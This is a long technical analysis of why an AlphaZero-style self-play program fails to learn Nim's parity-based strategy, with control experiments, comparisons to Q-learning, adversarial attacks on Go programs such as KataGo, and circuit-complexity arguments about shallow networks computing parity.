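A program trained by self-play can play badly for several reasons. Its network may be unable to learn the rule from any data. Its games may rarely reach the positions on which researchers later test it. The results of those games may label too many positions wrongly, or training may stop too early. Each of these problems also makes the others worse. The learning curves show that training failed on seven heaps, but not why.

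Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to find the cause, both on the five-heap board, which has 3,840 positions. In one, they kept the training method and replaced the network. In the other, they kept the original network and training method but changed the game so that parity no longer mattered.

### Lookup tables in place of the network

A lookup table has a separate entry for every position, so it can represent any strategy exactly. Zhou and Riis used one table for move probabilities and one for values. At the start, every legal move in a position has the same probability and every value is 0. The program then plays and searches as before, and updates the entries for the positions it meets:

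π(a) ← (1 − η) × π(a) + η × (the search's frequency for a)

v ← (1 − η) × v + η × (the new target value)

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far an entry moves towards its target. Suppose η is 0.1 and the program reaches [1,2] for the first time. The three moves a1, b1 and b2 each start at 33.3 percent. If the search's frequencies are 24, 68 and 8 percent, the entries become 32.4, 36.8 and 30.8 percent, so one good search is enough to rank the winning move, b1, first. Old errors fade with repeated visits, and after 20 more updates only about 12 percent of an entry comes from its earlier value.

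After 500 iterations, both tables were right in about 80 percent of positions. For choosing moves, that was roughly twice the network's accuracy. The search and self-play games could therefore produce targets good enough to teach a table the winning move in most positions. This is the study's best evidence that the network itself limited the program on five heaps.

The value results are harder to interpret. Zhou and Riis's learning curve puts the network at 90 percent accuracy, ten points above the table. They nevertheless wrote that the table's final accuracy closely matched the network's, and inferred that values are considerably easier to generalise than moves. That inference also fits badly with parity as the explanation, because a player who can judge every Nim position can find the winning moves by trying each move and judging the resulting board. If parity stops a network from choosing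 moves, it should also stop the network from judging positions. The network's high score more likely comes from the large share of wins on this board, since always answering "win" also scores 90 percent. The table doesn't benefit from this, because its entry for an unvisited position stays at 0.

### Why the tables stopped at 80 percent

An accuracy of 80 percent leaves 768 positions wrong. For the policy table, if the measure counts losing positions as failures, they could account for up to 384 of these errors. The other errors, at least 384, would be in winning positions.

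Incomplete coverage of the board's positions probably explains many of the errors. Zhou and Riis found that accuracy rose with the number of distinct positions the program had visited. Self-play tends to leave gaps because a program plays a narrower range of games as it improves. In the five-heap opening, the trained network gave the winning move e9 a prior of 97.9 percent, and a search of 10,000 simulations explored only two moves to any significant extent. After e9, only a tenth of the board's positions can still occur. Noise at the root and random choices in the first three moves add some variety, but a program that has learned e9 will seldom see the rest. Entries it updated only a few times may also still reflect the poor searches of early training.

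Zhou and Riis intended the small board to rule out insufficient exploration as a cause, and concluded that it was not the problem. The tables support only the weaker conclusion that exploration was good enough for a table to reach 80 percent. Insufficient exploration may still have reduced accuracy.

It may also have hurt the network more than the table, because each program trained on its own games. If the network settled on e9 sooner, it would have trained on fewer of the positions that Zhou and Riis used to test it. Training the network on the games that the table's program played would remove this difference. The value targets may also have differed. The study describes the table's targets as coming from the search, while the network's came from the results of games.

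Zhou and Riis did not repeat the experiment on seven heaps, where the network's choices were close to random. A table would probably do badly there too, since training averages only about one visit per position. The five-heap result therefore doesn't show that the network caused the failure on seven heaps.

Sorting the heaps by size before each table lookup would make the comparison practical on the larger board, since the order of the heaps makes no difference in Nim. It reduces the five-heap board from 3,840 positions to 728, and the seven-heap board from 645,120 to 21,318. With 50,000 games, each seven-heap entry would get nearly 40 visits on average. Sorting gives the program no information about parity, so it would still have to learn the winning moves from play.

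### A game with separate heaps

For the second experiment, Zhou and Riis kept the board [1,3,5,7,9] but made the game partisan by dividing the heaps between the players. Player 1 may take counters only from heaps a, c and e, which hold 15 in total, and Player 2 only from b and d, which hold 10. A player with no counters left to take loses.

The best strategy is to take one counter at a time. A player's moves don't affect the opponent's heaps, so each player only needs to make their own counters last as many turns as possible. A player with eight counters gets eight more moves only by taking one each time. The player to move wins if they have more counters than the opponent. If the totals are equal, the player to move runs out first and loses.

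The policy network converged on this strategy within ten training iterations. In Zhou and Riis's example position, [1,3,5,5,2], each player has eight counters. With Player 1 to move, the network assigned 93 percent of its probability to taking a single counter: 53 percent to e1, 29 to c1 and 11 to a1. With Player 2 to move, it assigned 64 percent to b1 and 19 to d1.

The example is a weak test because the totals are equal, so the player to move loses against correct play. Taking one counter is still sensible, since the opponent must then also take exactly one to keep the win. But the example only shows a preference among losing moves, so it doesn't test the ability to find a winning one.

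Zhou and Riis took the contrast with ordinary Nim as support for parity being the main obstacle. The experiment does rule out some simpler explanations. The program can learn a game from self-play, the LSTM can train on this form of input, and a gross programming error in the shared code is less likely. But removing parity also changed several other features of the game:

| | Ordinary Nim | Separate heaps |
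|---|---|---|
| What the best move depends on | Every heap on the board | Almost nothing |
| Winning first moves | 1 of 25 | 11 of 15 |
| Evidence from part of the board | Little or none | Useful |
| Effect of a small mistake | Gives the win away | Often none |

The first difference matters most. A network could ignore the board, give a high probability to a1, b1, c1, d1 and e1 in every position, and play perfectly. The program removes illegal moves from the network's output, so it would discard moves on the opponent's heaps and on empty heaps. Learning a fixed answer is much easier than learning a rule that depends on the position, whether or not that rule involves parity. The study reports no accuracy for the value network in this game. That figure would have been more informative, because judging a position does require comparing the two totals.

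The game is also much more forgiving, since Player 1 can take up to five counters on the first move and still win. Even when both players are weak, the one with more counters tends to win, so the labels are informative from the first games. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the network learned quickly because parity was removed, because the best policy was nearly constant, or because the labels were better.

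### Training on correct answers

Researchers can also train a network on correct answers instead of self-play games. If the network still fails, better games or a better search would not have been enough.

Suitable networks exist for small boards. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose designers calculated its weights from Bouton's rule, without training. It plays three-heap Nim with up to seven counters per heap and never loses from any of the 448 winning positions. Networks can also learn parity through training. In their 2023 work, Zhou and Riis trained an LSTM with only 16 units, an eighth of the width they used for Nim, and it learned the parity of random 20-bit strings perfectly from correct labels.

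Schulman's 2017 experiment, which Shipman quoted, also succeeded, with up to ten heaps. The design he sketched suits the task well because the network receives one heap at a time and applies the same update after each, as a person would when computing a nim-sum. The training target was the nim-sum itself, so the network did not have to learn that this was the useful quantity.

Networks with less help have done worse on large boards. Riis trained a network on positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, with the sizes in binary and every winning move marked as correct. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units and was trained for 200 passes over 800,000 examples. When its input was only the current position, it chose a winning move in about 8 percent of test positions. A player with no information about the nim-sum would score roughly 7 percent, because there are 15 possible nonzero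 nim-sums and each legal move wins for exactly one of them.

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with 5 to 15 heaps of up to ten counters. Most of its models did not exceed 20 percent accuracy at predicting optimal moves, although they too were trained on correct examples. Their input listed the starting heaps and the moves made so far, so they also had to compute the current position.

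Learning can therefore fail on large boards even without noisy labels. On the smaller boards of the Nim study, the combination of the network and the noisy labels from self-play may cause the failure. A table can tolerate many wrong labels if training visits each position often enough, because only the average for that position has to be right. A network has to find a rule that connects the positions, and for parity, wrong labels make such a rule much harder to find. The same self-play data could then be good enough for a table but too noisy for an LSTM that would have learned from correct labels.

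### Programs that learned Nim by Q-learning

Other reinforcement-learning programs have learned Nim, mostly with fewer heaps and an older method called Q-learning. In its basic form, Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for every move a in every position s. In a two-player game, each move brings an update such as this one:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s,a) + α × target

The target is 1 if the move takes the last counter. Otherwise it is the negative of the opponent's highest estimate in the new position. The constant α plays the same role as η in the lookup tables.

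This target avoids much of the noise in AlphaZero's labels. In the earlier game between two weak players, AlphaZero would label [1,2,3] as a win for A, because B missed the winning reply to c3. Q-learning uses B's best reply instead of the one B played. Once the table lists b1 as a winning move from [1,2,0], the update moves the value of c3 towards the correct value, −1.

Järleberg's *Reinforcement Learning on the Combinatorial Game of Nim* used Bouton's rule as an exact benchmark and found that Q-learning converges to the optimal strategy under certain assumptions. The standard convergence guarantee for Q-learning requires the program to keep trying every move in every position, which is realistic only on small boards. Lord and Graham's *Reinforcement Learning and the Game of Nim* (2015) compared Q-learning with SARSA under three training regimes and analysed how the methods scale. SARSA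 is a closely related method whose target uses the next move actually played, so, unlike in Q-learning, mistakes in play affect its estimates.

Small boards are easy enough to use in university exercises. In Rhodes College's *Project 4*, students write a program that uses Q-learning to find the best strategy for both players on three heaps. Harvard's *Nim* exercise uses heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which allow 384 positions, and trains the program for 10,000 games. In both exercises, the player who takes the last counter loses. Fantini's *Q-Nim* used a fully connected network instead of a table, and reported that it also learned three-heap Nim when trained by deep Q-learning.

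Like the lookup-table experiment, these results show that reinforcement learning can find good play without the rule when the program can visit every position many times. None of these projects combines a network with AlphaZero's tree search on five to seven heaps, so they neither reproduce nor contradict Zhou and Riis's result. Training the same LSTM on the same boards with deep Q-learning would be a useful comparison because it would change how the program labels positions but not the network.

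### How much the authors claim

Zhou and Riis list several limits of their study. An LSTM processes the heaps in order, so it can produce different outputs for [1,2,3] and [3,2,1], although the order does not affect correct play. They did not try networks that ignore heap order, such as Deep Sets or transformers without positional information. Such networks could make a large difference, since the seven-heap board has 30 times as many positions as distinct sets of heap sizes. They also did not search exhaustively over network designs, input formats and training schedules, and they left Gumbel AlphaZero and AlphaZero-based methods for solving games exactly to future work.

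They acknowledge that poor performance in a new implementation does not by itself show that a method is flawed. They write that their aim is "not to definitively prove an empirical impossibility" but to diagnose and illustrate the difficulties.

The study makes stronger claims elsewhere. The abstract attributes the failure to a "deeper representational bottleneck" that goes beyond noisy labels and complicated data. The conclusion describes a vicious cycle that "makes true expert-level mastery impossible" and calls the limitation of AlphaZero's current form profound and fundamental.

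The experiments support the cautious version. They show that one LSTM, trained on a small scale, chose winning moves about half as often as a table did on five heaps. An LSTM can represent the rule in principle, and the experiments don't show that this one couldn't, or that no other network would learn the rule by self-play. They also leave open how much of the failure on seven heaps came from wrong labels and from training on too few of the possible positions.

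### A better test of parity

The most useful further control would be to train the same LSTM on the seven-heap board, using an oracle to label the value and every winning move correctly. Researchers could reuse the positions from the original self-play games and change only the labels. If the network then learned to play well, the original labels would be the main problem. If it still failed, they could add correctly labelled examples of other positions on the same board to see whether better coverage helped.

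This would separate the network's effect from that of the labels, but it would not show that parity in particular is difficult. To test that, the LSTM should also learn other rules on the same positions. On the seven-heap board, 41,472 positions have nim-sum zero and are losing. A comparison rule could mark the 41,472 positions with the fewest counters, breaking ties at random. A third set of labels could mark 41,472 positions chosen at random, so a network could learn these labels only by memorising them.

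All three cases would use the same inputs, network and proportion of marked positions. If the network learned the counting rule easily but predicted the nim-sum on unseen positions no better than it predicted the random labels, parity would be the most likely cause. If it also failed on the counting rule, the cause would be the network's design or its training settings.

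## Related blind spots in chess and Go programs

Zhou and Riis see the failure at Nim as an extreme form of a weakness that self-play programs also have in chess and Go. To support this, they tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero on several positions, including one they built to depend on parity, and cited two studies in which strong Go programs made mistakes that amateurs would avoid.

### How a chess ending can depend on parity

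A player is in zugzwang when every legal move makes their position worse, so they would rather pass, which chess does not allow. Every losing position in Nim that still has counters is a zugzwang. For example, a player who could pass at [1,2,3] would leave the opponent with the losing position.

In chess, zugzwang matters mostly in endings, when harmless moves run out. Suppose neither king can move without losing, and the only other moves are single steps by pawns that face each other across five empty squares in total. Either player can advance a pawn, and each advance uses up one empty square. The player to move makes the first, third and fifth advances, and the opponent then has to move a king and loses. With four empty squares, the player to move loses instead, so the result depends on whether the number of empty squares is odd or even.

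A king can sometimes reverse such a result by returning to its square in three moves while the opposing king has to go back and forth in two. The same position then comes up again with the opponent to move. A knight can't do this, because each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so it can only return after an even number of moves.

### Leela Chess Zero on three positions

Zhou and Riis used Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's design, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero itself. In a position for which AlphaZero's evaluations are public, both programs chose the same move, and after about four million simulations their estimates of White's winning chances were 73.1 and 73.5 percent.

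In the position built to imitate Nim, White has a king on g1 and pawns on a2, c3, f6 and h6. Black has a king on g8 and pawns on a5, c7, f3 and h3. (A letter and a number name a square, and the move c4 takes a pawn to c4.) Neither player wants to move on the side of the board where the kings stand. If White's king moves, one of the nearby black pawns can advance and become a queen. If White pushes a pawn there, Black's king captures it and stops the other one. The same is true for Black with the colors reversed.

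The game therefore depends on the a-pawns, with two empty squares between them, and the c-pawns, with three. Each pawn move uses up one or two of these squares. Whoever runs out of these moves first has to move on the other side of the board and loses. White's only winning move is c4, which leaves two empty squares on each file. White can then answer each of Black's pawn moves with one of the same length on the other file, and so make the last pawn move.

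Leela's policy network gave the winning move c4 a prior of 20.7 percent and the losing move a4 a prior of 50.4 percent. Its value network correctly rated the position after c4 as good for White, at 0.806, and the positions after the three other leading moves as bad, at between −0.63 and −0.88. The search switched to c4 after adding only a few nodes, or positions, to its tree. A program that tried each of these four moves and compared the values would have found the win, so the example is weak evidence that Leela's networks cannot judge parity.

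The position also differs from the Nim game that Zhou and Riis compare it to, which has heaps of three and two and a limit of two counters per turn. In that game, clearing the heap of two also wins, because it leaves the opponent a heap of three, which is a losing position. Leela's preferred move, a4, does the equivalent on the chessboard by filling both squares between the a-pawns, but it loses. Black replies c6, and White's c-pawn can then advance only one square because it has already left its starting square. After White plays c4 and Black plays c5, White has no safe move left.

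The two other mistakes that Zhou and Riis describe do not involve parity:

| Position | Highest prior | Move Zhou and Riis give as winning | Result of the search | What the win requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn ending | a4, 50.4% | c4, 20.7% | Found after a few nodes | Counting spare moves |
| Mate in two | Knight to f7, 60.7% | Queen to g8, 16.0% | Found after 15 nodes | A queen sacrifice |
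| Mate in five | Rook to a5, 35.9% | Rook to c2, 16.5% | Not found after more than a million nodes | A rook sacrifice |

In the mate in two, White gives up the queen and then mates with the knight. The network's first choice, moving the knight to f7, gives check and still forces mate, but two moves later, so it is not really an error.

The mate in five arose in a game against the conventional engine Stockfish 12, after Leela blundered with a bishop move. In the winning line Zhou and Riis give, every White move is a check, so Black never gets to use a spare move and counting spare moves would not help. Zhou and Riis note that alpha-beta search, a form of minimax skipping lines that cannot affect the result, typically finds this mate instantly.

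In each of the three positions, the winning move in the table had the second-highest prior, between 16 and 21 percent, so the search was not close to ignoring it, as it was with the winning move e7 in the Nim search described earlier. In the mate in five, the obstacle probably came later in the line, perhaps at the rook sacrifice on the second move. The search handled the parity position easily, and the one position it failed on was purely tactical, so these examples give no evidence that Leela finds parity harder than tactics. Zhou and Riis write that Leela generally struggles to evaluate positions involving zugzwang, waiting moves and similar themes, but testing that would require many such endings and a comparison set of similar endings without zugzwang.

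The engines are also old. Zhou and Riis used a Leela network from the project's T60 training run and quoted engine ratings from August 2021, when Leela was rated 3336 and Stockfish 14 was rated 3555. A later version of Leela that uses a different type of network, a transformer, won a major engine competition in 2023, according to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024). We can't infer from the 2021 results how current versions of either engine would handle these positions.

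### Adding stones that do not matter

In Go, two players place black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for positions where a small, irrelevant change makes a strong program play badly. They added one or two stones to positions from recorded games and used a program running 800 simulations to check that each extra stone changed the player's winning chances no more than a pass would. An attack succeeded if the program under test chose a good move in the original position and a clearly bad one in the altered position.

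Lan and colleagues could add two stones to the board and make KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, play a losing move in 58 percent of the AlphaGo Zero games they used. KataGo ran 50 simulations per move. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against networks without search. Amateur players checked the mistakes and agreed in 90 percent of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior.

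The 58 percent is the share of games in which a deliberate search found at least one bad position, so it does not mean that KataGo blunders in 58 percent of positions. The altered positions are also artificial. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) objects that KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win.

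This weakness is in one respect the opposite of the one in Nim, where a good network has to respond to even a single added counter. The Go program went wrong because it responded to added stones that Lan and colleagues had chosen to leave the winning chances almost unchanged.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo through ordinary games, in which their program could only place stones or pass. They trained this program, the adversary, with a variant of AlphaZero's method. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions with more search.

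Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Lan and colleagues objected that this depended on an unusual scoring method. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

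The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the new method. The adversary builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a large ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but Wang and colleagues found that it typically predicts a win with more than 99 percent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

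KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games to this adversary when using 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, which is enough for it to play far better than any human. More search helped, but the adversary still won 82 percent of 50 games at one million visits per move and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million. With so few games, those two figures could be off by more than ten percentage points. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

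The adversary is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should win practically no games against them.

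### Why a ring of stones causes trouble

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in an online discussion of the attack. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The network could learn to count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone.

Suppose three stones in a row have one, two and one liberties of their own. A running total passed from stone to stone, left to right, goes from 1 to 3 to 4, which is correct. In a closed ring of stones with four liberties, the running total has no endpoint. It is 4 after one circuit and would be 8 after a second, so a group that is close to capture can look safe.

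A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu thought that training would do little to teach a network this, because large endangered rings probably occur in less than 0.1 percent of games. Small rings are common and cause no trouble. As evidence, Wu noted that KataGo's misjudgements disappear when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this account is broadly right.

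Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution was responsible by training a Go program with a vision transformer, in which information can pass directly between any two points of the board. The program played at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, but even with 65,536 visits it lost 78 percent of its games to an adversary retrained against it. Convolution is therefore not the only possible cause. The rarity of large rings in self-play could still be one, because the transformer also learned from its own games. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play itself, since a program that only plays against itself may have little reason to explore unfamiliar positions.

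### Defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary, it won 47 percent of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 visits per move.

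Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions and tried a second defence, in which they retrained KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds. They then trained another adversary separately to attack the final version of KataGo. The table shows how new attacks fared against each defence:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
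| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

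In the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

The defences increased the computing power needed for an attack and, in some cases, made attacks much less effective against a program that searched longer. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5 percent as much computing power to train as the version it attacked, but its win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent when that version searched eight times as many positions. Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced, but failed against some new variant. To a human player, the variants of the ring attack look much alike and are about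 equally easy to stop.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) have since reported some improvement from a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 games from the original ring attack, the probability of a successful attack was 24 percent against the mixed network and 70 percent against a purely convolutional one. They trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, not by self-play. Because the 24 games already existed, the test does not show how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it, and the other defences failed against such adversaries. The newest KataGo network in any of these tests dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder to beat.

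### Whether the Go failures come from parity

Zhou and Riis correctly write that their results align with the work on attacks against Go programs, because both show that such programs have not mastered every legal position. By their standards, Lan and colleagues' altered positions show that KataGo is not an expert. The ring attack shows that it is not a champion either, because KataGo loses complete games from the normal starting position to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

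None of these studies traces the failures to parity. In Go, a group is captured when it has no liberties left, whether it started with an odd or an even number. When two groups race to capture each other, one liberty can decide the result, but in the simplest case the players only need to compare the groups' liberty counts. The separate-heaps version of Nim, which Zhou and Riis's program learned quickly, also depends on comparing two totals.

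Ladders, another known difficulty for Go programs, are closer to Nim because a small change far away can reverse the outcome. In a ladder, one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board, and a single stone in the ladder's path can decide whether the group escapes. But a network can learn to detect that stone without computing a parity. Ju and colleagues' mixed network raised the accuracy of recognising ladders from 59 to 80 percent.

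The effect of extra training data also suggests that the causes differ. According to Wu, KataGo's judgement of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months, once a few tenths of a percent of its training games began from such positions. This is consistent with KataGo having seen too few of them before. But rarity cannot explain why the seven-heap Nim program failed even on its own starting position.

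## Changes that let a network follow the winning rule

According to Zhou and Riis, a program can overcome the difficulty with Nim only if its designers build the theory of impartial games into it or find a network design that is better at detecting parity. Riis took up network design in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, a 2024 paper heavily revised in October 2026. He proves that a restricted kind of network cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size, then describes three changes that remove the obstacle: showing the network the previous position, letting it play out several kinds of simulated game, and feeding it one heap at a time.

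### The barrier for shallow networks

The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, in which every unit outputs 0 or 1. A unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and outputs 1 if the total reaches its threshold. Weights and thresholds are never negative and come from a fixed list of values that is the same for every board size. A unit may also negate an input, so that its weight counts when the input is off. The number of units may grow at most polynomially with board size.

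The fixed list keeps thresholds low, so a few inputs are always enough to switch a unit on. Suppose a unit has 80 inputs, each with weight 1, and a threshold of 3. It outputs 1 if and only if at least three inputs are on. We can replace it with a circuit that has one AND gate for each of the 82,160 possible triples and an OR gate to combine their outputs. If the threshold could grow to half the number of inputs, here 40, the same construction would need about 10²³ AND gates.

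Replacing every unit this way turns the whole network into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of levels and polynomially many gates. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class AC⁰, and complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that parity is not in it.

The two-level case, an OR of several ANDs, shows why parity needs so many gates. The circuit must output 1 only for strings with an odd number of 1s. If one of the ANDs ignores a bit, it accepts two strings that differ only in that bit, and one of these has an even number of 1s. Every AND must therefore check all the bits, so it accepts only one string. Four bits require eight ANDs, and 49 bits require about 280 trillion. Extra levels reduce the number, but with any fixed number of levels it still grows faster than any polynomial as the number of bits increases.

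Such circuits can't even do usefully better than guessing. On random strings of n bits, their margin over a coin toss shrinks almost exponentially with n. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a study of what transformers can compute without writing out their reasoning, states this known bound.

To connect this to Nim, Riis uses boards with one heap of two beside a row of single counters, written [2, b₁, …, bₘ], where each b is 0 or 1. Only the heap of two has a 1 in the twos column, so the winning move is in that heap. It must leave b₁ ⊕ … ⊕ bₘ counters there, which is the parity of the row, so knowing the move gives the parity. A network of the restricted kind that always found the winning move would therefore give an AC⁰ circuit for parity, which does not exist. So no such network design can produce an expert for every number of heaps.

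Riis used the proof assistant Lean to check this argument and the constructions described below. The Lean proofs assume the theorem that parity is outside AC⁰ rather than proving it.

### Networks the theorem does not cover

The theorem describes what happens as boards grow and does not apply to any particular size. A seven-heap board has finitely many positions, so a large enough network of the restricted kind could store the right answer for each position.

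Riis's theorem also does not cover the LSTM in the Nim study, because it includes recurrent networks only if the number of updates stays below a fixed limit. An LSTM makes one update for each item it reads, so the number of updates grows with the board, and that is enough to compute parity exactly. The theorem therefore can't explain why that program failed.

Ordinary networks also use negative weights and thresholds that can grow. The zigzag formula for parity given earlier needs both because it subtracts some units from others and its largest threshold rises with the number of bits.

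Whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute parity depends on its numerical precision. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that such transformers stay within AC⁰, which excludes parity, if the number of bits per value is fixed. If that number grows with input length, they reach TC⁰, a larger class whose circuits can count how many inputs are on and so can compute parity.

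32-bit values almost always have enough precision for inputs of realistic length, according to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025). But the paper also notes that more and more language models run with 8-bit, 4-bit or even 1.58-bit values. Riis originally offered the restricted network as a simplified picture of such low-precision models. But the 2026 version notes that low precision alone does not put a network in the restricted class. For example, a network with 8-bit weights can still add up many positive and negative terms.

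### Copying the opponent's change

A player who leaves two equal heaps can then copy the opponent's moves without considering the whole board. The same strategy works on any board with nim-sum zero if the player copies the XOR change rather than the number of counters removed.

The XOR change of a move is the old size of the heap ⊕ its new size. Suppose the board is [3,5,6], which has nim-sum zero, and the opponent plays b1. The heap of five becomes four, so the XOR change is 5 ⊕ 4 = 1. The player now looks for a heap that can change by 1 as well:

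| Heap | Before the opponent's move | After it | Size after a change of 1 | Legal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| b | 5 | 4 | 5 | No |
| c | 6 | 6 | 7 | No |

The only legal reply of this kind is a1, which leaves [2,4,6]. Its nim-sum is zero again, because two equal changes cancel.

If the nim-sum is zero before the opponent's move, afterwards it equals the XOR of the changed heap's old and new sizes. That value is never zero, and Bouton's proof shows that a legal move can always return a nonzero nim-sum to zero.

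A network can follow this rule if it receives two frames, the previous position and the current one. Only one heap differs between them, so the network doesn't need to compute a parity across the board. For each binary digit, it only has to detect whether any heap changed in that digit, which is an OR that a single unit with a threshold of 1 can compute. Riis built a complete move selector from such operations and proved that it needs at most 42 layers of restricted units, whatever the number of heaps. Much shallower networks may be enough.

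In Nim, the current position contains all the information a player needs, but the earlier frame makes the answer easier to compute. AlphaZero already receives several recent positions, unlike the program in the Nim study.

The copying rule works only if the nim-sum was zero before the opponent moved, because copying restores that earlier nim-sum. Suppose the opponent opens the five-heap game, which starts with nim-sum 9, by playing a1 instead of the winning e9. This changes the nim-sum by 1. If the player copies that change with e1, the board becomes [0,3,5,7,8], whose nim-sum is 9, and the opponent again has a winning move. The correct reply was e8.

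A first player could still become a champion on this board with very little knowledge. It would memorise the opening move e9, which leaves a nim-sum of zero, and copy the opponent's change on every later turn, without ever computing a nim-sum across the whole board. It would not be an expert, because it couldn't take over a game in which the previous position was not balanced.

In the earlier version of the paper, Riis claims that a simulated game between two copying players shows whether any given starting position is winning. The single heap [2] is a counterexample. The first player has no change to copy, so it makes a default move and takes one counter. This is a change of 2 ⊕ 1 = 3, and copying it would turn the remaining heap of one into a heap of two. That is illegal, so the second player also makes the default move, taking the last counter and winning. The simulation makes [2] look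 like a losing position, although the first player could have won by taking both counters. In the 2026 version, Riis claims only that copying works from nim-sum zero.

### Reading the nim-sum from simulated games

Another way to compute parity with a shallow network is to run it many times. In a rollout, the program plays a complete game from the current position, with both sides following one fixed policy. The player who starts wins if the game has an odd number of moves, so the result gives the parity of the number of moves.

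Riis designed one policy for each binary digit. The policy for the ones digit always removes one counter. The policy for the twos digit removes two counters at a time while some heap has at least two, then removes the remaining counters one by one. The policy for the fours digit starts with four at a time, and so on. These are poor ways to play Nim, but the lengths of the games are informative. Here are the games from [3,4,5], whose nim-sum is 2:

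| Policy | Large removals | Single removals | Total moves | Result for the player who starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | none | 12 | 12 | Loss |
| Two at a time | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 7 | Win |
| Four at a time | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 6 | Loss |

Reducing a heap by twos takes an odd number of moves exactly when the heap has a 1 in its twos column. The second game has five such moves, so the twos digit of the nim-sum is 1. The single removals at the end add the parity of the ones column, which the program already knows from the first game and can cancel. Here that parity is even, so the results directly give a ones digit of 0, a twos digit of 1 and a fours digit of 0. The nim-sum is 2, and the program can choose a2.

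Each move of such a game takes only a shallow computation. The parity comes from the game's length, which grows with the number of counters. Four games, each with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, could last up to 1,200 moves in total.

If the program has only one of these policies, playing more games doesn't help, because every game returns the same digit or combination of digits. With heaps of up to 15 counters, a program with no information about the nim-sum finds a winning move about once in 15 tries. Riis proved that one digit raises this to at most about two in 15 as the number of heaps grows. This limit applies only to Riis's own family of policies and a restricted way of using their results, not to search in general. AlphaZero's search also works differently, since it stops each simulation at a new position and uses the value network's estimate there.

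Errors in a learned policy can also quickly ruin the signal. A random board with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters holds 150 counters on average, so the one-at-a-time game lasts about 150 moves. If each move has an independent 1 percent chance of flipping the result, the final outcome is correct only 52 percent of the time. The same formula applied to the noisy labels in self-play. Riis's bounds imply that a program would need between 40 and about 1,700 such games to be right three times in four. Repeating the game helps only if the errors differ from game to game, and a policy that always makes the same move in the same position repeats its errors.

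### Adding one heap at a time

In the letters that Shipman quoted in 2017, John Schulman had proposed a network that would compute the nim-sum more directly. The network receives one heap at a time, written in binary, and updates an internal memory after each. After the last heap, a second small network turns the memory into a single score for the position.

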